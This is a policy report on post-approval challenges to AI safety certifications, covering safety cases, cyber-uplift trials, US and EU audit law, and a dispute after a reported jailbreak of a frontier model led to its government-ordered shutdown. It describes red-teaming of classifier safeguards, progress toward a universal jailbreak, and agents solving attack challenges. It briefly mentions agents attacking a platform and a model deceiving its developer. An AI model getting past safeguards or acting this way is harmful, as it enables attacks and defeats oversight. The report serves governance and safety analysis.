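# Should AI safety certifications be open to adversarial challenge after approval?

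## What does it mean to challenge a safety certification after approval?

A safety certification is a finding by someone other than the developer that an AI model, AI system or safety practice meets stated criteria. The certifier is the private or public body that issues it. In a challenge, someone other than the certified developer presents evidence after approval and asks for the approval to be re-examined and changed. The challenger might be a security researcher, a customer, a rival company or a member of the public. "Approval" covers both certifications and government clearances, such as a regulator's permission to sell a drug. Patent offices, drug regulators, software companies and standards bodies all have some experience with outsiders contesting settled decisions. Whether AI certification should give outsiders a formal right to do so is an open policy question.

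This report uses the international definition of certification in ISO/IEC 17000, the standard vocabulary for testing and inspection: "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons", as quoted in IAF's *What is certification?* (2021). Under ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a third-party assessor must be independent of whoever provides the product and must have no interest in it as a user. A developer that tests its own model carries out a first-party assessment, and so does a consultant whom the developer hires and controls. A bank that tests a model before buying it carries out a second-party assessment. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a page on which a European data-infrastructure association reproduces the ISO definition, notes that the assurance an attestation gives "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

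AI certifiers often attest to a safety claim, a statement that a named model, in a named setting, keeps a named risk below a stated level. Some claims are worded in a way that makes them almost impossible for a challenger to prove wrong. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose independent audits of the leading AI companies and give sample findings for each level of rigour. At the lowest level, the auditors report that, in three weeks of testing, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". That sentence would remain true even if someone later showed that the system can do this, because it describes only what the auditors found.

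### One certificate, four ways to be wrong

A bolder certificate is easier to reason about. Suppose a certifier has written, "Model M, version 3, does not give novices meaningful help with cyberattacks." This example is invented, but a certifier could have real evidence for such a claim. Between September 2025 and January 2026, researchers at the RAND research organisation ran a randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They gave half of 157 participants access to AI chatbots and the other half none, then set them all hacking challenges (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). The difference AI made, which researchers call uplift, was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. A certifier with such a result for model M could have written the certificate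 in good faith.

A chain of reasoning connects a trial of that kind to the words "does not give meaningful help". *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) lays out this chain for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a risk is acceptable. The template starts from the broad claim and picks a concrete threat, for example a technical non-expert who uses the model to perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. It then picks tasks to represent the threat, usually capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a hidden string in a target system. The model's scores on those tasks are the final link. Every link rests on an assumption, and the template lists "defeaters", or reasons why a link might not hold. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats an argument with unresolved defeaters as incomplete.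 A challenge is in effect a defeater that an outsider raises after the certifier has signed off.

The test may have been unsound. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes reviewers who ask whether capture-the-flag exercises measure real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving, and whether a test is too hard to detect a danger the model could already pose. The second problem arose in the RAND trial, where nearly all participants failed the harder attack chains with or without AI, so those results cannot show much about whether AI helps. Goemans and colleagues add that evaluators under commercial pressure could choose tasks the model does badly on, or fail to draw out its full ability with better prompts, tools and extra training.

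A challenger may also argue that the test was sound but someone misreported the evidence. In the mildest form, a claim goes further than the data support. On the easiest attack chain in the RAND trial, AI access raised the completion rate of novices by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for technically skilled participants. Aguirre and colleagues fairly call this limited evidence of higher uplift among novices, but a certifier who reported it as "no meaningful help" would be claiming more than the trial supports. More seriously, a developer might leave out unfavorable test runs or submit a weaker version of the system than the one it sells. Brundage and colleagues write that, at the lowest of their assurance levels, auditors take a company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment.

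A third possibility is that the certificate was right but the model, or its use, has since changed. AISI tested one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release, then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved state of the same model). The newer one did better on cyber tests and was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. Changes in use can matter as much. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges from the RAND trial to Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer by itself, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every capture-the-flag challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, on prompts that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge. Both the models and the way of using them were new, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain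 came from each. But a customer could connect version 3 of model M to such a program without altering the model, and a certificate that names only the version would still look valid. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on (version, safety configuration, route of deployment) and to lapse or drop a grade when one of them changes materially. They concede that there is no agreement yet on what counts as material.

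Finally, someone may find a new attack, such as a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Whether a jailbreak contradicts the certificate depends on why the certifier believed the claim. Goemans and colleagues distinguish inability, where the model could not help an attacker even without safeguards, from control, where the safeguards stop it from helping. A jailbreak shows nothing important if model M lacks the skill to help, but one good jailbreak can be enough to contradict the certificate if M has the skill and refuses to use it.

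An unsound test and misreported evidence are errors by the certifier, because the certificate was wrong on the day it was issued. This holds even if the developer supplied the false record, though most of the blame then moves to the developer. A changed model, a changed use and a new attack are new facts, which a careful certifier may have had no way to foresee. The distinction is not always clear, since leaving out a jailbreak that was already circulating when the certifier ran its tests was an error. It can also be unclear why a later result conflicts with an earlier one. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies that include a 2024 biology trial with 15 teams, which found no significant uplift, and a 2026 study in which AI raised the accuracy of 57 novices about fourfold. These two studies differ in both their design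 and the models they used, so citing the later one against a certificate based on the earlier one would not by itself show that the earlier test was unsound.

### How a challenge differs from an appeal, an audit or a lawsuit

Someone who challenges a safety certification after approval contests the decision to grant it, whereas existing appeals procedures serve clients who want a decision reconsidered. *Complaints and Appeals Management for Certification Services* (2024), the policy of the large inspection company Bureau Veritas, reproduces the ISO definitions, under which only the person or organisation that provides the assessed object, or is itself that object, can appeal a certifier's decision. Anyone else who is dissatisfied can make a complaint and expect a response. The certifier handles both, using staff who did not carry out the audit. In British law, *Operational obligations of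 notified bodies*, a schedule to a UK regulation, similarly requires certifiers to let clients appeal the refusal, restriction, suspension or withdrawal of a certificate. The list omits the grant of a certificate, because no client would want to appeal it.

A scheduled re-audit may reach the same result as a challenge, but it starts on a set date rather than in response to evidence. Under the EU's AI Act, certificates can last four or five years before re-assessment, depending on the type of system (European Commission, *Article 44*). RAND's trial of 2025 chatbots ended in January 2026, and agents that made its findings outdated were publicly available by April.

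An incident report describes something that has happened, whereas a challenge to a certification can rely on a flaw that has not yet hurt anyone. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an incident as a real-world event that has led to harm, loss or a breach of policy, and a flaw as a set of conditions that allows such a breach. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* Members of the public can also report one, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. These reports alert the authorities but do not oblige a certifier to reconsider its approval.

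An injured person can sue for damages, and a court can award them while the certificate stays in force. The certificate may even help the defendant, since Brundage and colleagues expect audits to serve as evidence that a company took reasonable care. A whistleblower complaint comes from someone inside the company, and legal protection mainly covers retaliation against that person. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, for example, lists stronger protections for employees who report safety violations. An employee's disclosures may well become evidence in someone else's challenge, especially if a developer has misled the certifier.

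### Six choices in every procedure

"Adversarial" here has its legal sense, a form of argument, rather than its usual machine-learning sense, an input built to make a model fail. The challenger argues against the approval, the developer answers, and a third party decides. For model M, a researcher might file a transcript in which version 3 gives a beginner step-by-step instructions for a break-in. The developer might reply that the beginner was really a professional, or that the same instructions are on the first page of a web search, and a neutral third party would weigh the two arguments. Each side has a reason to look for facts that the other would rather not raise. The dispute process in *Frontier AI Auditing* does not let an outsider act as the challenger. Companies can correct draft findings and take disagreements to arbitration, but the arbitration is between the company and its auditor.

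Anyone who designs a challenge procedure has to answer six questions. The table shows a restrictive and a permissive answer to each for model M's certificate.

| Choice | Restrictive answer | Permissive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Customers who use version 3 | Anyone, rival developers included |
| On what grounds | Errors in the original assessment | Errors and new facts |
| With what evidence | A full repeat of the trial | One attack that others can reproduce |
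| Before whom | The certifier's own staff | A panel independent of certifier and developer |
| What happens meanwhile | The certificate stays in force | The certifier suspends it until the decision |
| What the decision can change | The wording of the certificate | The certificate itself, and any permission to deploy that rests on it |

Standing is the rule that decides who may file a challenge. It is fairly simple when an AI system has denied someone a loan, because the person with the grievance is obvious. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), which deals with decisions of that sort, asks for clear eligibility, easy filing, impartial review and remedies that correct the mistake. But a wrong certificate for model M endangers whoever a novice happens to attack, and those people do not know beforehand that they will be targets. If only injured parties could file, nearly every challenge would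 have to wait until after the harm.

The choices also constrain one another. Documenting a jailbreak requires only access to the model, so almost any competent outsider can do it. Showing that the test was unsound requires the test design, which the certifier may have kept private, and showing that the developer misreported its results requires internal records. A procedure that demands full proof at filing will therefore receive challenges about new attacks but seldom about false records, whatever grounds it permits. As judges of a challenge, certifiers know the case best, but Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors whom the developer pays may feel that future work depends on favourable findings. Suspending a model during a challenge is practical only if it runs on the developer's own servers. Goemans and colleagues note that nobody can effectively take an open-source system offline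 once others have copied it.

### The case for and the case against

Those who favour a right of challenge start from the limits of what certifiers can know. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers cannot find all the critical flaws in their own systems, especially when people use them in settings nobody considered during development, and that outside experts and users bring different knowledge, independence and speed. A certifier is better placed than the developer in some respects and worse in others, and it cannot keep looking indefinitely. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even their lightest audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, recount McCubbins and Schwartz's 1984 argument that the US Congress need not send out "police patrols" to watch the bureaucracy if private parties can raise a "fire alarm"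 when something goes wrong. The private parties do the work of finding problems, and officials behave better when they expect an alarm. A formal right also makes the alarm harder to ignore. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge, as one of the defeaters of their own safety case, that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model even when monitoring reveals a serious new risk.

Opponents reply that an approval is useful because it settles the question. Customers, insurers and public agencies want a certificate so that they don't have to test the model themselves, and they lose that benefit if anyone can reopen the question at any time. The developer also has to answer every filing, including those from a competitor trying to delay a launch or learn how the model works. The literature on fire alarms gives this objection some support. Cameron and Gordon describe research in which the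 people who raise alarms are biased, complaining when a decision hurts them but keeping quiet when an equally mistaken decision helps them. They also describe research in which people raise so many alarms over marginal matters that the overseer stops listening. Their own analysis of elections finds that a rival candidate's accusations can inform voters very well, but only if voters can check them with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent calls the accusations fake and voters often disregard them. A jailbreak that the judge can rerun in an afternoon would be easy enough to check, but an argument about whether 157 people were the right ones probably wouldn't be.

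## Which AI safety approvals exist in 2026, and who can contest them?

In December 2026, a researcher with a repeatable attack on a certified AI model would struggle to find anywhere to challenge the certification. American states have begun to regulate the private auditors who check AI developers, members of Congress have proposed federal licences for them, and the European Union has its own system of certifiers. These schemes mostly let outsiders complain about an auditor or report an incident, and officials decide whether to act. California and Illinois have passed laws on AI safety audits, but neither law gives outsiders the right to have an audit's finding reopened. The EU's AI Act may give them that right for a small group of products, depending on how courts interpret one sentence about appeals.

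Several of the schemes have yet to start work, and they differ in what they approve.

| Scheme | What someone checks | Who checks | Legal effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Controls that a developer needs to comply with state law | Private auditors, some with a state designation | Evidence in a later harm suit | Law; main duties start in 2028 and 2029 |
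| Illinois, SB 315 | Compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks | A private auditor whom the developer hires | Developer must publish a redacted report | Law; audits start in 2028 |
| Great American AI Act | Compliance with the proposed law | Federally licensed auditors | Large developers must retain one | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Whether a developer keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low | Federally licensed auditors | Developer must answer each recommended fix | Bill, sent to committee in July |
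| June 2026 executive order | New frontier models | The federal government | Developers take part by choice | Signed |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Conformity with the Act | The developer or, for some systems, a private certifier | Developer may not sell the system without it | Starts in December 2027 and August 2028 |

### California's two laws on auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 concerns independent verification organizations (IVOs), private AI assessors that a government designates or licenses. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how an IVO qualifies. Applicants will have to show technical expertise, describe the tests they plan to use and stay independent of the companies they assess, although those companies may pay them at market rates. California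 will then be vouching for an IVO's competence but not for any model, since the law disclaims any "recommendation or endorsement by the state".

No developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before deploying a model in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. Developers do have one reason to take part. If someone sues over harm from a model, SB 813 makes an audit that followed the state's chosen standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can cite the audit in its defence, and the plaintiff can argue that the auditor used an unsound test.

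SB 813 does provide for action against a bad IVO. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and those procedures must consider six grounds:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentation, including in audit reports
- conflicts of interest
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

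Some of these grounds would cover an IVO that ran an unsound test or misreported its results, but none clearly covers a careful IVO whose finding became outdated because the developer changed the model or someone discovered a new jailbreak. The law also does not specify who may report such grounds to the agency.

Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a California agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law. The registry's website must let any natural person report misconduct by an auditor, even if that person is neither a customer nor a victim. A research institute could not file a report in its own name, but one of its staff could.

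A complainant can also allege that an auditor breached specific duties in AB 1405. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, assign people with the right expertise, and describe any gaps in the evidence they saw. They must keep the documents behind their results for ten years, and they must not stop their employees from reporting violations. A researcher who thinks an auditor tested model M with exercises far too easy to reveal a danger could frame this as a breach of professional standards.

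The agency "may investigate" a complaint but is not obliged to. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the matter to the state Attorney General. The auditor first receives written notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. The complainant has no equivalent right to reply, to see the auditor's answer or to appeal if the agency does nothing. For licensed accountants, the agency passes confirmed violations to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures.

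Neither law provides a way to reopen an audit finding. The agency could strike off an auditor for incompetence without anyone having to withdraw, correct or repeat its audits. Outsiders may not even know what the auditor found, because AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the developer but doesn't require either to publish it. The annual reports that SB 813 requires from IVOs cover their methods, funding and governance, but don't have to include findings about particular models.

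Supporters of the two laws see them as a starting point. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, told CIO Dive that she saw the laws as a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". The missing procedure would matter more if audits were required, because more people would rely on the findings.

### Mandatory audits in Illinois

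In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year if its models are among the most compute-intensive. Comparable laws in California and New York only require developers to describe how they use third parties.

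The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks. A framework is the developer's own published plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An audit of compliance is narrower than a certificate of safety. Suppose a developer had followed its framework and a researcher then showed that model M helps novices break into computer networks. The auditor's finding could still be correct, because the developer did what it had promised. To contest the finding, the researcher would need to show that the developer had departed from its plan, for example by skipping a test or ignoring one of its own thresholds.

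Illinois makes an audit easier to contest in one respect, since the developer must publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The report has to explain the auditor's methods and any material departures from the rules. But the developer makes the redactions, which may cover trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, and these could hide much of the test design. State officials also receive the redacted version. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report.

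A member of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state, but the definition excludes most flaws that have not yet hurt anyone. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft or loss of control of a model that results in injury or death. The only category that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, so a working jailbreak would not normally qualify. The state must review reports from developers, but only "may review" qualifying reports from the public.

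Only the Illinois Attorney General can sue under the state's law. Developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the law sets no penalty for an auditor who reaches the wrong conclusion. Illinois also has no equivalent of California's registry. If an outsider proves an audit wrong, the developer can wait for the next year's audit unless the Attorney General decides that the developer itself broke the law.

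Virginia is still considering whether to have IVOs. An act in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026) directed a legislative commission to study the idea and report by 1 November 2026. The commission had to consider the size of the risks, the available metrics, other states' practices, the cost, and whether a state agency could license the assessors. The act did not require it to consider what should happen when an assessor makes a mistake.

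### Federal proposals

The federal government has so far relied on cooperation. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an opinion piece by two members of Congress, describes participation as voluntary. A developer worried about an unfavourable review can therefore decline to take part. An outsider who contested a favourable review would be challenging a result that the developer never needed in order to release its model.

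The two legislators, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, announced a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in the article. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would have the head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body for AI testing and standards, license IVOs, and would require large developers to retain one. In July the two legislators and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from the same framework. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to committee on 23 July.

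The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed American proposal for handling an approval that no longer holds. The bill would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to keep a federally licensed IVO on continuous duty. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Anyone contesting such a finding would have to argue about the benefits as well as the danger.

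Between these reports, the IVO would have to monitor whether its earlier findings still hold. If it determines from new information, new capabilities or a changed model that a favourable finding "is no longer valid", it has seven days to send a supplemental report to the developer and the Commerce Department. The developer then has a week to explain what it will do, and the IVO has another week to judge whether that is enough. The developer must send its response and the IVO's opinion to the department within 21 days of receiving the supplemental report. On paper, this process corrects approvals quickly, and it covers new attacks and changed models, which California's grounds for disciplining an IVO largely do not.

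The procedure gives challengers no formal role, however. A researcher could send the IVO a transcript of a successful attack on model M, which would presumably count as new information, but the seven days start only when the IVO makes its determination. The bill sets no deadline for reviewing outside submissions and doesn't require anyone to answer them. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could order a fresh assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This is close to what a challenger would want, but nobody outside the government would have standing to request it.

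The bill also gives an IVO mixed incentives to admit a mistake. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence on finding that models it verified failed to keep risk acceptably low. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer did not carry out. This defence works well for an IVO that notices a new danger and warns about it, but is little help to one that discovers a flaw in its own original test, because it fails if the problem came from "any deficiency in the IVO's assessment". Such an IVO would have a legal duty to report a fact that could end its business, which is a good reason to let someone else raise the flaw.

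Injured people could seldom challenge an IVO's assessment in court. The bill would make licensed IVOs immune from suits over catastrophic harm unless a victim can prove by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The plaintiff could not demand internal documents until the IVO had had a chance to ask for dismissal and the court had ruled on any such request. One argument for immunity is that few firms would agree to assess catastrophic risks if one error could bankrupt them. But immunity removes one of the ordinary ways to discover that an assessment was careless, and the bill does not give outsiders a replacement.

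The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. An IVO that finds such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The developer could demand a hearing, see the evidence and apply to have the order lifted. An outsider would have none of these rights and could not formally apply for an order, so evidence like the reported jailbreak that took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline in 2026 could lead to an order only if an official or an IVO took it up.

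If passed by Congress, the bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning third-party audits of catastrophic risk. This would probably displace the Illinois audit, although the bill includes a very similar annual compliance audit. States might then lose the power to add a right to challenge developers' audits.

### Certifiers and complaints under the EU's AI Act

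The EU has had private certifiers for industrial products for decades, and its AI Act extends the system to some AI. The Act calls them notified bodies because a national authority checks their competence and notifies the European Commission of them. A notified body must be independent of the developer, anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and the developer's competitors. It examines the technical documentation and the developer's quality controls, and may demand further tests or run them itself. After issuing a certificate, it audits the developer periodically, and the developer must seek its approval for changes that could affect compliance.

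Few AI systems will need outside certification under the EU AI Act. The Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, lending or policing, but the developers of most of these systems assess their own compliance. Among the stand-alone uses the Act lists, only biometric systems can require assessment by a notified body (an independent certifier), mainly when the developer has not fully applied harmonised European standards. AI inside products such as medical devices is assessed by the certifiers that already handle those products. In 2026 the EU postponed the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

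Under Article 44 of the Act, a notified body that finds a system no longer compliant must suspend, withdraw or restrict its certificate, unless the developer fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The article also requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions, "including on conformity certificates issued". A developer would rarely appeal against a certificate it had asked for, so these words could be read as allowing third parties to appeal. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have offered appeals to "parties having a legitimate interest in that decision", but the final text dropped that phrase and does not specify who may appeal. Under the usual rules of certification only the client can, and a notified body could reasonably argue that the Act was not meant to change this. A rival company or a consumer group could also make a respectable case, based on the wording,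 that third parties may appeal.

The Act's right to complain is open to more people but gives them less power. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to believe the Act has been infringed may complain to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products already on sale. The authority must take complaints into account, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a decision on whether a particular certificate was correct. As in California, a complainant can also complain about the certifier. The Commission must investigate, where necessary, when there is reason to doubt a notified body's competence, and it can ultimately suspend or withdraw the body's designation.

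An authority that takes up a complaint has more power than anyone has under the American schemes now in law. If it has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk, it must evaluate the system, even if the system is certified, and can order the developer to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Under Article 82, it can also act when it finds that a system fully complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The challenger then does not need to prove that the certifier made an error, because a new attack on a properly certified system would be enough if the authority found the resulting risk serious. Objections to the standards on which a certificate rests follow a separate procedure.

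The large general-purpose models behind most chatbots do not receive a certificate that anyone could contest. Their developers must assess and reduce systemic risks themselves, under the supervision of the European Commission's AI Office, which has had full enforcement powers since August 2026. If a scientific panel of independent experts suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" setting out the facts and its reasons for concern. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Researchers outside the panel cannot issue an alert themselves and would have to persuade the panel to issue one. Companies that build products on a model can complain directly to the AI Office, but the EU AI Act does not give the general public this right in the same form.

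### Two contests over safety claims

Outsiders have contested safety claims in 2026 without any formal procedure. In February, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI had rated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to prevent any model with that rating from acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

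OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber ability with the ability to work autonomously over long periods, and it did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had the latter. The two sides disagreed partly about how autonomous the model was and partly about the meaning of a document that OpenAI had written and could rewrite. A neutral panel could have settled both questions fairly quickly, but the California Legislature's *SB 53* does not provide one. It leaves enforcement to the Attorney General, who can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Midas Project could publish its evidence and urge the Attorney General to act, but it could not compel him to investigate, OpenAI to produce its test results, or anyone to restrict the model in the meantime.

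Broader claims can still go to court. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026), and nonprofits sued five developers to block further work on the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had far better evidence when it contested a claim by Anthropic, because it had seen internal company data. In November, METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and found that it had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they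 had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research.

METR had this evidence only because Anthropic agreed to provide it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion. Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR could not require Anthropic to correct the August report or accept METR's estimate, and no certifier or regulator had to choose between the two accounts.

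## What happened when a reported jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline?

The Midas Project and METR could publish their objections but could not change what a developer sold. Amazon had far more effect in June 2026, when it told the US government that its researchers had found a jailbreak in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. About a day later, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and a sister model, Claude Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide. Amazon was in effect challenging the safety of a model that the government had already helped to test. No procedure existed for hearing such a challenge, so officials used a power meant for controlling exports.

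### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, through Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for general use and relied heavily on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. The claim that Fable 5 was safe therefore depended on its safeguards rather than on the model being unable to do harm, and a good enough jailbreak would defeat that claim.

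Before the release, the US government, the UK's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But on release day the head of AISI's red team wrote that it had made "substantial progress" towards one, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). His team had obtained malicious answers to single questions within hours, and after two more days could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row.

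It is unclear how far the government had approved the release. Anthropic says it received explicit approval to deploy Fable 5, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to the company had earlier made a weaker claim to Axios, that Anthropic gave notice of the release several times and the government did not object. The June executive order makes reviews voluntary and explicitly avoids a licensing regime, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes. There was no certificate whose wording a challenger could compare with the evidence.

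Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share its researchers' report. At least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

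Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone. Lutnick seems to have intended this. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick the order meant "we can't have the model out", and that Lutnick answered, "That's the point."

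The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department can require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and its published advice since 2009 had been that remote use of software is not an export. The department had some reason to worry about foreign access. The White House told Axios that an entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had gained access to Mythos a few weeks earlier. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without needing to be threatened.

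On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement, but only for Mythos 5. He withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

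### Was the jailbreak serious?

The administration says Anthropic could have avoided the order. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks also said the government acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence and had to work out for itself which report had prompted the order.

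The two sides also disagreed about what the jailbreak could do. Officials maintained that it unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the jailbreak gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

Anthropic called the finding narrow. In Amazon's tests, Fable 5 had identified some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's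 response was "way out of line with what's actually in the research report".

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, which might also have worked on harder targets that only Mythos 5 could break into. Mowshowitz, who thought there had been no real jailbreak, proposed settling this with a test on real software in which only Mythos had managed to find and exploit a flaw. Testers would compare how well people could attack that software using the reported technique on Fable 5 and using weaker models. If the first group did no better, the technique would be harmless in practice. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it did not describe such a test.

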